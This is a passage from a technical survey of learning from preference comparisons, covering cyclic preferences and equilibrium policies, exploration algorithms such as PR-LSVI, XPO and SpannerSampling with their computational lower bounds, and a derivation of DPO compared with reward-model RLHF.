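and a policy is optimal if this is at least zero against every other policy.

Ordinary MDPs are a special case in which M(z, z′) = r(z) − r(z′), so the average margin is the difference between the two policies' average rewards. Using win rates as margins can give a different answer even if the judge follows a Bradley-Terry model, for the same reason that the policy with a 10% chance of earning 1 lost to the one that always earned 0.01. To recover the reward-maximising policy from such a judge, Colaço Carr and colleagues fit M so that the logistic function of M matches the win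 rates. With enough data, M becomes the difference in rewards.

The environment can change which mixture is best. Suppose a robot performs routine A, B or C at each step, and the judge's win rates are the same as before. Routine C overheats the motor, so the robot must do A or B next. It can spend at most half its time on C, which makes the mixture with 4/7 on C impossible. The optimal policy is now to alternate between C and A, which raises A's share from 1/7 to 1/2 and leaves B unused. This policy's win rate is 60% against a robot that always does A, 65% against one that always does B, and 52.5% against one that alternates between B and C.

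### Why the policy needs no memory

A stationary policy uses the same rule at every step, possibly a randomised one, and looks only at the current state. The proof that such policies are good enough assumes that the environment is unichain, meaning that under any fixed deterministic rule, the system eventually settles into the same group of states wherever it starts, and keeps revisiting them.

A policy's result depends only on its occupancy measure, because the comparison uses randomly chosen moments and ignores their order. Every occupancy measure must satisfy a balance condition, that the system enters each state as often as it is there:

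sum over a′ of x(s′, a′) = sum over s and a of P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a).

Conversely, any x that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of a stationary policy, which chooses action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total time spent in s. A policy with a long memory therefore does no better than a stationary one with the same occupancy measure. The set of occupancy measures is closed and convex, so the game has an equilibrium.

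The optimal policy may have to be random, though. An ordinary unichain MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but if the robot's motor never overheated, every fixed routine would lose to another.

### A linear program over frequencies

The standard linear program for a two-player game has a variable for every deterministic strategy. With 20 states and four actions, there are 4^20, or about 10^12, deterministic stationary policies. Colaço Carr and colleagues instead use the frequencies x(s, a) as variables, and there are only 80 of these.

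The program must also make sure that no opponent can beat x. It does this with a number v, the margin that x guarantees, and one number h(s) for each state:

maximise v

subject to, for every s and a: (average margin of x against (s, a)) + (sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) h(s′)) − h(s) ≥ v,

with x satisfying the balance equations, never negative, and adding up to one.

Without h, the constraint would be too strict because it would treat the opponent as able to spend all its time on any one state-action pair. In the overheating robot example, alternating between C and A has an average margin of −0.1 against C, but no opponent can do C at every step. If h is 0.1 higher for the overheated state than for the normal one, the constraint for C becomes −0.1 + 0.1 ≥ 0, and the constraint for doing A while overheated becomes 0.1 − 0.1 ≥ 0. In effect, h counts the state in which C leaves the opponent against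 it. All the constraints hold with v = 0, which is the best possible value in any such contest because a policy always ties with itself.

For S states and A actions, the program has SA + S + 1 variables and 2SA + S + 1 constraints. With 20 states and four actions, that is 101 variables and 181 constraints, compared with 80 variables and 101 constraints in the linear program for an ordinary MDP of the same size. Both kinds of problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time, and allowing cycles adds little to the program's size.

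The learner needs more information, however. An ordinary MDP with 80 state-action pairs has 80 rewards, while an arbitrary preference margin has a separate value for each of the 3,160 pairs of state-action pairs. The linear program assumes that all these values and the transition probabilities are known. If the judge's answers are noisy, each unknown margin takes many comparisons to estimate. The theorem covers only the computation time after these quantities are known.

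The other main restriction is that the judge compares moments, so it can't express a preference for variety or for doing things in a certain order unless the state records the relevant history. Putting the whole history into the state would cover any preference between runs of fixed length, but the number of states would grow exponentially with the length, so the polynomial-time result doesn't remove the difficulty that Chen and colleagues faced. The unichain condition rules out tasks in which a robot can end up permanently in either of two rooms, since the long-run shares would depend on how it started. Adding a small chance of returning to the start at every step restores the condition but changes the task slightly.

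### Hedged Policy Iteration

When the linear program is too large, Colaço Carr and colleagues use an iterative method, Hedged Policy Iteration (HPI). It starts with a policy that chooses every action equally often and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the current policy's occupancy measure.
2. Give each state-action pair a temporary reward, its average margin against a random moment from the current policy.
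3. Compute the long-run value of each action under these rewards, including its effect on later states.
4. Multiply each action's probability by the exponential of its value times a learning rate, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.

The method returns a policy whose occupancy measure is the average over all iterations, because the current policy may never converge. In the three-option example, mostly choosing A raises the temporary reward of C, mostly choosing C raises that of B, and mostly choosing B raises that of A.

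After K iterations, the best opponent's average margin over the returned policy is at most

4 M_max τ √(ln A / K).

Here M_max is the largest margin, A is the number of actions, and τ bounds how long the effect of the starting state can last. The theorem also requires the environment to be aperiodic, meaning that it doesn't return to the same states in a fixed rhythm. With four actions, margins of at most 0.5 and τ = 10, the bound guarantees a margin below 0.01 after about 5.5 million iterations. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, but τ may grow with that number.

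Colaço Carr and colleagues compared neural-network versions of HPI with SPPO (Self-Play Preference Optimization), which Swamy and colleagues introduced in 2024. They used 13 simulated robot tasks, most with runs of up to 2,048 steps, and measured how quickly each method improved, with ten training runs each. In eleven standard tasks, the margin was a difference in rewards, so there were no cycles. HPI was clearly better than SPPO on six of these and clearly worse on one. HPI-Clip, a variant with clipped updates, was better on seven and worse on one.

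The other two tasks had cyclic preferences, and both versions of HPI clearly outperformed SPPO on them. In one, a walking robot's high postures were preferred to fast ones, fast ones to stable ones, and stable ones to high ones, so the best policy spends a third of its time on each. Colaço Carr and colleagues estimated how far each policy was from optimal by training an opponent against it, and a better opponent might have found larger weaknesses.

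Much of HPI's advantage seems to come from better credit assignment. SPPO receives a preference only at the end of a run and spreads it evenly over all the steps, while HPI receives a margin for each step. Colaço Carr and colleagues found that SPPO did worse in most environments when it averaged its feedback over more steps. The experiments therefore compare two kinds of feedback as well as two ways of solving the game. HPI still did better when the algorithms had to learn the margins from 100,000 comparisons. But the runs in those comparisons came from earlier training with the true margins, so the learner didn't have to discover good behaviour by itself.

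### Equilibria for language models

For language models, the usual formulation is Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for an equilibrium between two policies that each give one complete response. It uses the same Kullback-Leibler penalty of strength β as reward-based RLHF. Returning an average of all past policies, as HPI does, is impractical here because it would require storing and running every earlier version of the model.

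Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, give an algorithm whose latest policy converges by itself. Each update has two parts. Let θ be the list of the policy's scores for all responses, where a higher score means a higher probability, let θ_ref be the same list for the reference model, and let w(π) be the list of win rates against policy π. The algorithm first takes a trial step to

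θ′ = (1 − ηβ)θ + ηβθ_ref + ηw(π),

where η is the learning rate. It then goes back to θ and takes the real step with the same formula, but uses w(π′), the win rates against the trial policy. Responding to where the policy is about to be, instead of where it is now, stops it from chasing its own past choices around the cycle.

Each update multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by 1 − ηβ and adds an error that depends on the noise in the win rates. But the theorem requires η to be at most 1/(β + 2n + 1) for n possible responses. With three responses and β = 0.01, reducing the distance by a factor of 1,000 takes up to about 4,800 updates. With a million responses, it takes up to about 1.4 billion, and a language model has far more than a million possible responses.

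Zhou and colleagues also trained a language model with two billion parameters, using another model as the judge. EGPO's best version beat the starting model 77.4% of the time, compared with best results of 72.9% for Nash-MD and 71.9% for MPO, two other Nash methods. But MPO beat Nash-MD in 51% to 54% of direct comparisons, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as non-transitive behaviour by the judge. Both methods beat the starting model, so these results don't form a cycle, and a judge with a utility could produce the same pattern if one model's responses varied more in quality than the other's.

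EGPO's analysis assumes the learner can estimate the win rate of any response. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that first has to discover the useful responses. It proves that INPO, a Nash method that collects comparisons of its own latest responses, can need a number of samples exponential in 1/β. In the paper's worst case with β = 0.01, the policy has at least a 50% chance of staying a constant distance from equilibrium for the first nine billion samples, because it almost never generates the responses that would reveal its weaknesses.

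Their algorithm ENPO avoids this exponential by adding a second policy that looks for opponents the data cover poorly, and by limiting how far the main policy moves in each update. The regret bound grows like √T over T rounds, but the number of comparisons in round t is proportional to t³, so 100 rounds take about 25 million comparisons, ignoring constants. Nan and colleagues tested a less demanding version on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. At its best setting, it scored 47.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 45.8% for INPO and 40.8% for XPO, which assumes a Bradley-Terry judge. But the training preferences came from a reward model that scores each response separately, so they contained no cycles. The gains may come from better exploration or more stable updates, and they don't show that the equilibrium is a better target.

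A Stackelberg game gives another target. The leader chooses a response, and the follower sees it before answering. In the three-option example, the follower answers A with C and wins 70% of the time, answers B with A and wins 90%, and answers C with B and wins 60%. The leader therefore chooses C, which loses least often. Randomising wouldn't help, since the follower sees the actual choice. A language model trained as the follower could be used to improve the leader's draft, but with cyclic preferences it would replace C with B, B with A, and A with C again, with no natural place to stop.

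## The computing cost of finding good outcomes to compare

However the learner defines the best option, the judge can only compare outcomes that the learner has produced. Suppose a language model answers a hard question correctly once in a million attempts, and all its wrong answers are equally worthless. If both answers in every comparison come from this model, it takes about 500,000 comparisons on average to get one that includes a correct answer. Until then the judge can only guess, as it does when comparing two failed runs in the example of the door with two buttons. Numeric scores wouldn't help either, because they would all be zero.

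The learner could avoid most of these judgments if it knew which outcomes to show the judge. Some exploration algorithms can identify those outcomes from very little feedback, but the computation may take far too long.

### Optimism and the search it requires

Most of these algorithms rely on optimism. Suppose the learner estimates that option A is worth 0.6, give or take 0.05, and option B is worth 0.5, give or take 0.3. An optimistic learner tries B, because B could be worth 0.8 and A at most 0.65. If B turns out to be that good, the learner gains. If not, the result narrows the range for B, so the learner can't keep overestimating it.

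In a task with several steps, an optimistic learner considers every reward function and environment that fit the data, and picks the combination in which some policy earns the most. This takes little computation if the states fit in a table and the learner receives a reward at each step. The learner adds a bonus to the reward of every state and action, larger for those it has rarely tried. It then uses dynamic programming to find the best action in each state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on back to the start.

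This method fails when the judge compares whole runs, because the uncertainty about a run is not the sum of separate uncertainties about its steps. Suppose a task has two steps, and at each the learner can press "up", worth w, or "down", worth −w, where w may be positive or negative. The run "up, up" is worth 2w, which is uncertain, while "up, down" is worth exactly 0. The second press that makes the run more uncertain depends on the first press, so the learner can't choose the second without knowing the first.

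Wu and Sun explain why earlier algorithms for learning from comparisons were too slow. Some search through all the reward functions that fit the answers about whole runs, which takes time at least exponential in the length of a run. Others, such as the one in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, look for the two policies whose average features differ most in directions that the data cover poorly. Dynamic programming can't find this pair. For an arbitrary measure of coverage, the problem is NP-hard even with one state per step and two actions, because Max Cut is a special case. Each step is a node, and the action at that step puts the node in one of the two groups. The measures that arise during learning may be easier, but no general method is known.

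### The same gap without a judge

Exploration can be just as hard to compute without comparisons. Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, study Block MDPs, where a few hidden states produce a huge variety of observations, as when a learner sees the delivery cart only through a camera. The learner has a set of candidate rules for identifying the hidden state from an image, one of which is correct. The number of runs the learner needs grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. For 2^100 rules this logarithm is only about 69, but the first algorithms went through the rules one by one.

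Later algorithms replace this list with a prediction routine, since neural networks are often good at prediction. The simplest routine predicts a number, such as the future reward, from one image. Rohatgi and Foster cite a proof by Golowich and colleagues that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can explore using this routine alone for some sets of rules. Rohatgi and Foster prove that a routine that predicts from two images, for example how likely one is to follow the other, is enough. Under a mild condition it is also necessary, because any efficient exploration algorithm can be turned into such a routine. If the learner can return to any situation it has already seen, one image is enough. These results concern only reaching every hidden state, so the difficulty doesn't depend on how a judge gives feedback.

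The gap between data and computing time closes for some classes of tasks. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) covers tasks in which the current state and action determine the next state, and the Bellman equation turns any linear value function into another linear one. Its algorithm goes through the steps in order and builds a small set of policies that cover the possible features at each step.

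### Random noise in place of the search

For linear MDPs with comparisons, Wu and Sun replace the optimistic search with random noise. In each round, their algorithm PR-LSVI does the following:

1. It fits reward weights to the judge's answers so far.
2. It adds random noise to the weights, with more noise in directions that the compared runs have covered poorly.
3. It works backwards from the last step, estimates the reward that will follow each state and action, and adds noise to these estimates as well.
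4. It runs the policy that looks best under the noisy estimates, and also the policy from the previous round.
5. It asks the judge to compare the two runs if it is uncertain enough about the answer.

In the example with "up" and "down", the noise gives w a definite value. Dynamic programming chooses "up" twice if that value is positive and "down" twice if it is negative. These are the two most uncertain runs, and the learner finds them without a search. Ordinary dynamic programming works even though the judge sees only whole runs, because the noisy weights give every step a definite reward. In any round, the noise has at least a fixed probability of making the plan optimistic, which is enough for the proof.

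The noise can also produce estimates that are far too high for states and actions the learner has hardly tried. In those cases, the algorithm replaces the estimate of future reward with the maximum possible reward over the remaining steps.

The algorithm draws pairs of noisy reward functions and measures how much the two functions in each pair differ on the reward gap between the runs. It requests a comparison from the judge only if the average difference exceeds a threshold c. It would never request a comparison of "up, down" with "down, up", because the two runs have equal reward under every value of w. Averaging over random draws is computationally easy, whereas Wang and colleagues' interface has to find the two candidates that differ most, which can be hard.

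Drawing the second run from the previous round's policy can be more informative than running the same policy twice. As a policy becomes more predictable, its runs become more alike, and the learner gains little from comparing them.

Over T rounds with d features and a horizon of H, the guarantees are

regret: Õ(c√d T + d³H^2.5 γ√T + d^8.5 H^5.5 γ³)

queries: Õ(d⁴γ⁴/c²).

Here γ is √(κ + B²), where κ is the slope factor and B limits the size of the reward weights. If the learner sets c to T^(−b), with b between 0 and 1/2, the regret grows like T^(1−b) and the number of queries like T^(2b). If we ignore the other factors, b = 1/2 gives a regret of 1,000 over a million rounds but requires a query in every round. Setting b to 1/4 reduces the number of queries to 1,000 and raises the regret to about 32,000. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues (2023), which implies that no algorithm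 can improve on these growth rates, even for one-step decisions.

The other factors are large, however. With ten features and five steps, the last term of the regret bound is about two trillion even if γ is 1, while the regret over a million rounds can't exceed 10 million. Wu and Sun say that the dependence on d and H may be loose.

For a Bradley-Terry judge, PR-LSVI's running time is polynomial in the number of features, steps and actions. Wu and Sun describe it as the first algorithm, even for tabular tasks, to learn from comparisons with both polynomial running time and worst-case regret that grows more slowly than T. Wang and colleagues' tabular method is also efficient, but it guarantees only a good final policy and doesn't limit the losses during learning.

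Wu and Sun also give a version for nonlinear models, based on Thompson sampling. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible environments and reward functions, draws one of each, and plans as if they were true. Their guarantee bounds the average regret over the tasks the learner initially considered possible. Updating the distribution exactly can be very slow, so in practice developers approximate it, for instance by training several models on resampled data.

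### XPO: a bonus for leaving familiar responses

PR-LSVI has to evaluate every action in a state, which is impossible when an action is a language model's complete response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. But a language model can easily draw responses at random, and *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) analyses what a learner can achieve this way.

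The simplest method Xie and colleagues analyzed, OnlineDPO, draws two responses from the latest model, has them judged, and trains the model on all the judgments so far with the DPO loss. It has no mechanism for seeking out new kinds of responses. They proved that in the worst case, the number of judgments OnlineDPO needs is about the number of attempts the base model would need to produce a good response by chance.

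Xie and colleagues' own algorithm, XPO, adds a bonus to the DPO loss. In each round it looks for the policy π that minimises

DPO loss + α × (sum of log π(y′) over the reference model's earlier responses y′),

where α sets the strength of the bonus. The second term decreases when π gives less probability to the responses that the reference model usually produces. Suppose the reference model almost always gives one familiar response. A policy that copies it gets a bonus term of about 0 per round, while a policy that gives the familiar response half the time gets −0.69α. XPO therefore shifts probability to other responses until the judge's answers make this too costly.

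This is a form of optimism. DPO treats each policy π as the best one for some reward function r, under the usual penalty of strength β for moving away from the reference model π_ref. For each response y,

β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y) − V(r),

where V(r) is the highest penalised value that any policy can achieve under r. The average of the left side over the reference model's responses is lowest when V(r) exceeds their average reward by the largest amount. XPO therefore looks for a reward function that fits the judgments and also promises a large improvement over the reference model.

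With numeric rewards and d features, XPO needs on the order of d²/ε² judgments, up to factors for the range of rewards and the chance of failure. For ten features and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 judgments. This bound holds however rarely the base model gives a good response. With comparisons, the bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards, which SE-POPO was designed to avoid.

The bonus makes the loss harder to minimize. Foster and colleagues study linear softmax policies, which multiply the base model's probability for each response by exp(θ·φ(y)/β) and rescale the results to sum to one. Here φ(y) lists the response's features and θ lists their weights. Such policies include language models in which developers train only the last layer. The DPO loss uses the ratio of two responses' probabilities, so the rescaling cancels and the loss is convex in θ. The bonus uses the probability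 of a single response, so the rescaling remains and adds a concave term. The total is generally not convex, and a gradient-based method may stop at a poor local minimum.

### A lower bound on the number of draws

Foster and colleagues measure computation by counting how many responses the learner draws. The learner starts without information about which responses are likely under the base model or what features they have, and each draw reveals one response and its features. In the weaker setting, the learner can draw only from the base model. In the stronger one, it can pick any weights θ and draw from the corresponding policy. Foster and colleagues count judgments separately, so the learner can draw many responses and have only a few judged.

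The coverage coefficient measures how much the base model already knows:

C_base = max over prompts x and responses y of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x),

where π* is the best policy under the penalty. (The coverability C_cov used earlier is different, since it measures coverage by the best possible fixed distribution and not by the base model.) The main lower bound is that any learner that gets by with few judgments must make a number of draws of order

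min(C_base, exp(R_max/β)),

where R_max is the range of rewards.

Suppose again that the base model gives the right answer once in a million attempts, and that the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. At β = 0.03, the best policy almost always gives the right answer, so C_base is about a million. At β = 0.1, the stronger penalty means the best policy gives the right answer only 2% of the time, so C_base is about 22,000. In general, C_base can't exceed exp(R_max/β), because the best policy can't multiply any response's probability by more than this.

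The proof uses a problem with one good response, which the base model very rarely gives. Nearly always, it gives a worthless one. The good response's features point in a direction the learner doesn't know, and all other responses have features of zero. To find the good response, the learner can sample from the base model about C_base times, try different weights θ in the hope of making the good response more likely, or have at least an eighth of all possible responses judged. Changing the weights helps only if they point close to the unknown direction, and in a space with many dimensions a guess almost never does.

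The formal theorem assumes R_max = 1 and requires a number of draws equal, up to a constant, to the smallest of C_base, exp(1/(2β)) and exp(β²d/2). With β = 0.03, it requires on the order of a million draws in the example only if there are at least about 31,000 features. With ten features, the last expression is close to 1, so the theorem places almost no requirement on the number of draws.

The theorem's bound on draws is proved for numeric rewards, so comparisons don't cause it. The bound also applies to learning from comparisons, because a learner with exact rewards can simulate a judge's comparisons. XPO needs few judgments, but this doesn't contradict the bound, because XPO's guarantee assumes the learner can minimize the XPO objective, however much computation that takes.

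The bound matters little when the base model is good. Foster and colleagues cite 2024 experiments in which existing models produced good answers often enough for repeated sampling to find them.

### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues' algorithm SpannerSampling uses many draws to save judgments. Its first phase collects a varied set of pairs, called a spanner:

1. For each new prompt, it draws pairs of responses from the base model, up to a set limit.
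2. For each pair, it computes the difference in features and checks whether the pairs in the spanner already cover that direction.
3. When it finds a pair in a new direction, it has both responses scored, adds them to the spanner and moves to the next prompt.

In each round of the second phase, it improves its estimate of the rewards:

1. It fits reward weights to all the scores so far.
2. It draws a response y′ to a new prompt from the base model.
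3. It estimates how much better any other response y would be than y′, but sets this estimate to zero if the spanner doesn't cover the direction between them.
4. It keeps drawing responses from the base model and accepts each with a probability proportional to exp(estimate/β), until it accepts one.
5. It has y′ and the accepted response scored.

At the end, it returns one of the second phase's policies at random.

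In the example, if wrong answers have similar features and the right answer has different ones, the first phase can discard an average of about 500,000 pairs without consulting the judge. It then sends the judge the first pair that includes a right answer. The spanner's maximum size depends on the number of features and the required accuracy, but not on the number of draws.

The accept-or-reject step, called rejection sampling, turns draws from the base model into draws from a better policy without any training. The estimates in uncovered directions must be zero because a wrong estimate there could give a high score to responses that the base model almost never produces. The learner might then need many more than C_base draws to get one.

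With numeric rewards, SpannerSampling needs

judgments: Õ(R_max² d² / (β min(ε, β)))

draws: Õ(C_base R_max²/β² × judgments²).

For ten features, R_max = 1 and β = ε = 0.03, this is about 110,000 judgments, compared with roughly a million for a learner that waits to draw a right answer by chance. But if C_base is a million, the bound on draws is about 10^19, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm matches the lower bound in its dependence on C_base, but Foster and colleagues leave open whether the other factors can be reduced.

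The finished policy is also slow to use because it uses rejection sampling for every answer. With the constants in the published pseudocode, 10,000 rounds in the second phase and a coverage coefficient of a million, it needs about 2.5 billion draws just to set the acceptance rate for a single answer.

To use comparisons, the algorithm only has to replace the squared error in the reward fit with the logistic loss. According to Foster and colleagues, the guarantees stay the same except for a factor of exp(R_max) in the number of judgments. Every comparison in the second phase includes one response from the base model, so the judge's answers become one-sided as the other response improves.

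### Why a better training objective isn't enough

It would be more convenient to train a model that explores well, and then draw a single response from it whenever the learner needs one. Foster and colleagues call an algorithm proper if every response it submits for judgment is drawn directly from some policy in the trained class. OnlineDPO and XPO are proper, as is any method that only changes the training loss and then samples from the resulting policy. SpannerSampling is not proper, because it selects among its draws before submitting any for judgment.

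If the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no proper algorithm for linear softmax policies can keep both the number of judgments polynomial in d, 1/β and 1/ε and the running time polynomial in d, exp(1/β) and 1/ε. SpannerSampling achieves both bounds. The hypothesis is an unproven but widely used assumption that even randomised algorithms need exponential time to decide whether certain logical formulas can be satisfied.

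The proof builds a logical puzzle into the features. Each clause in the puzzle lists a few conditions that must all hold, and the goal is to set every variable to true or false so that as many clauses as possible hold. Each clause corresponds to a response, and there is also an empty response that provides no information. A policy gives the empty response almost every time unless its weights encode a good solution to the puzzle, so a proper learner has to solve the puzzle before it can show the judge anything useful. If it waited for an informative response to appear by chance, it would use up its judgments on the empty responses, because it has to submit those too. SpannerSampling can discard empty responses without submitting them.

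This answers a question that Xie and colleagues left open: under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can carry out XPO for all linear softmax policies. The theorem concerns the worst case, so developers can still train models on XPO's objective by gradient descent, as in the experiments with Llama 3. But they can't rely on XPO's guarantee on the number of judgments needed, because it assumes that training finds the true minimum.

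### Exploring token by token

A correct answer may be rare as a whole even though each of its tokens is common, as with the recorded runs of 20 steps. If the base model picks the right token half the time at each of 20 positions, C_base can be about a million, but the best policy's probability for any single token is at most twice the base model's.

Foster and colleagues' second algorithm, MTSS, uses this smaller ratio, C_token. It works backwards from the last token and fits a separate policy for each position. At each position, it keeps a set of informative partial responses so that it can return to them and try different continuations. The number of draws is polynomial in C_token and the number of judgments, but Foster and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because the exponents are much larger than SpannerSampling's.

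| Method | Judgments (numeric rewards) | Draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OnlineDPO | at least min(C_base, exp(R_max/β)) in the worst case | same as judgments |
| XPO | d²/ε² | no polynomial-time method for all cases, under the hypothesis above |
| SpannerSampling | polynomial, independent of C_base | proportional to C_base |
| MTSS | polynomial, independent of C_base | polynomial in C_token |

MTSS requires the best policy to be a linear softmax policy at every token. This condition can fail even if the reward is linear in the features, because the best next token also depends on how good the possible continuations are. The example of the door that opens only after the right 20 button presses shows why a condition like this is necessary. A base model that presses each button half the time has a C_token of 2, but finding the code still takes about half a million attempts on average. MTSS can't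 avoid this, because a set of features that satisfies its condition for every possible code would have to be exponentially large.

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) gives related lower bounds for methods that can draw the next token after any partial response. Their running time can grow exponentially with response length, with or without an approximate reward model that rates partial responses. In one hard case, with T tokens and B options for each, a method that can try Q candidates succeeds with probability at most Q/B^(2T/3). For 30 tokens with two options each, a method that can try a thousand candidates succeeds at most about 0.1% of the time.

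## Methods that save reward modelling, computation or questions

The algorithms with the best guarantees on the number of judgments often require a search that nobody knows how to do efficiently. Developers therefore also use methods that need less computation or fewer human judgments, even if their guarantees are narrower. One is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses no separate reward model and served as a baseline in several of the experiments above.

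### Deriving the DPO loss

The second stage of standard RLHF takes a fitted reward model r and looks for the policy with the highest average reward after the Kullback-Leibler penalty. For a single prompt, it maximises

sum over responses y of π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

The problem has an exact solution. Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and let

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

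Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Substituting this expression for r turns the objective into β log Z minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between π and π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

For a language model, nobody can compute Z, because it sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, got around this by using the fact that the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

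r(A) − r(B) = β log(π*(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π*(B)/π_ref(B)).

DPO replaces π* on the right-hand side with the policy it is training and, taking A to be the response the judge chose, uses the result as the predicted margin m in the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−m)). Minimising this loss fits a reward function and finds its best policy in one step.

Suppose the reference model gives three responses with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. Then Z is 2.79, and the best policy gives the responses with probabilities of 18%, 29% and 53%. The logarithm of the ratio of the best policy's probability to the reference model's is 0.97 for the third response and −0.03 for the second. The difference between these logarithms is 1, which is also the difference between the two responses' rewards.

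As an earlier section noted, comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to every reward. This does no harm here because β log Z is such a constant. A learner with numeric scores would also have to subtract one score from another for the same prompt before using this method.

DPO saves a lot of computation. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that the second stage of RLHF has to generate new responses throughout training, whereas DPO is a single round of supervised learning on a fixed dataset. DPO still needs the comparisons, and it can't discover good responses that the dataset lacks, so XPO adds a bonus for exploring.

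### Comparisons needed with and without a reward model

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two approaches for rewards that are linear in d_R features and log-linear policies (the linear softmax policies of the previous section) with d_P features. With n comparisons, and ignoring logarithms and how well the data cover the features, the shortfall in reward is of order

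RLHF: √(d_R/n)

DPO: d_P/(βn).

Both expressions omit the reward lost because the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. With ten features of each kind, β = 0.1, 10,000 comparisons and rewards between 0 and 1, they give 0.032 for RLHF and 0.01 for DPO. Below 1,000 comparisons, DPO's value is larger.

RLHF can reduce the loss from the penalty by making β very small, but DPO can't, because its own error grows as β shrinks. The best β for DPO is about √(d_P/n), which brings its error to √(d_P/n). Which method has the smaller error then depends on whether the reward or the policy has more features. The theorem for DPO requires policy features that can express every reward in the class, so d_P is normally at least as large as d_R. With ten reward features, 1,000 policy features and 10,000 comparisons, the error is 0.032 for RLHF and 0.32 for DPO. Nika and colleagues expect d_P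 to exceed d_R by more in tasks with many steps, where a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

They also bound the number of gradient steps. Each step multiplies the remaining error by about 1 − 1/n when fitting the reward model and by about 1 − β/n in DPO. With 10,000 comparisons and β = 0.1, reducing the error a thousandfold takes about 69,000 steps for the reward model and 690,000 for DPO. RLHF must then train the policy. This takes few steps in their analysis, but each step averages over all possible responses, and for a language model that average can only be approximated by generating text.

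A reward model has a further advantage when the reward is sparse, meaning that it depends on only a few features. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, construct a task in which only k of d features matter. With n comparisons, a reward model can use this sparsity to reach an error of about k log(d)/n. DPO's error is at least of order d/n, because DPO works with the policy's parameters, where the reward is no longer sparse. For 10,000 features, of which ten matter, and 100,000 comparisons, these expressions give 0.0009 for the reward model and 0.1 for DPO.

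Part of this advantage depends on computing time, because the estimator with the error of 0.0009 limits the number of features directly, which generally means searching through subsets of them. The usual convex substitute penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, and its error guarantee is only √(k log(d)/n), or 0.03. With more than about a million comparisons, that guarantee is no better than DPO's lower bound.

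### When a model is too simple

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy being trained can represent π*. RLHF assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward. Shi and colleagues work out what happens when either assumption fails, given unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy can express the optimum | Both find it | DPO is at least as good |
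| Policy cannot | RLHF is at least as good | Either may be better |

In the last case, the two methods perform equally well if the reward and policy classes correspond exactly, and collecting new comparisons during training can then outperform both methods. But if only the policy is too simple, even a sampling scheme designed for DPO can't always make it match RLHF. The upper right cell may describe some large systems, because developers have often used a reward model much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 system that used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion.

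Gopalan and colleagues give a small example in which DPO makes the policy worse. Three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the reference model gives each a third of the time. The policy has one parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so making the first response more likely makes the second less likely. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. With β = 1, DPO fits the reward difference of 1 between them by setting θ close to 1. The probability of the second response, which is the best, falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 1 to about 0.85. With the correct rewards, RLHF would set θ to about −1 and raise the average to 1.42.

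More comparisons can't correct this if the mix of pairs stays the same. The distorted utilities in the earlier section on mistaken link functions had a similar cause, because that fit also depended on which pairs the developer collected. But here the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, and the error comes from the policy class. Gopalan and colleagues propose a variant called AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to the loss so that the policy restricts the fit less. In their tests on language models, AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences more often than DPO did.

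### Finding a slope by comparison

DPO uses the gradient of a loss function, but a learner can also optimise without a gradient by comparing pairs of settings directly. If someone tastes coffee brewed at 91 and 93 degrees and prefers the second, their answer shows that the taste improves as the temperature rises past 92 degrees, but not how quickly.

The same method works with d parameters. Let f be the loss to minimise and g its gradient at the current setting θ. The learner picks a random direction u of length 1 and a small distance δ, and has the judge compare θ + δu with θ − δu. The losses of these two settings differ by about

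2δ × (u · g),

so the answer gives the sign of the slope in the direction u. If the loss rises in that direction, the learner records u, and otherwise it records −u. Averaged over many random directions, the parts at right angles to g cancel. What remains is an arrow in the direction of g with a length of about √(2/(πd)).

With 100 parameters, that length is 0.08, so a single comparison is mostly noise. After about 160 comparisons, the average has as much signal as noise. With exact function values, 101 evaluations would be enough to measure the slope in every direction. The two counts are of the same order, but the learner can never tell from comparisons how steep the slope is, so it has to set its step length in some other way, such as a fixed schedule or a line search.

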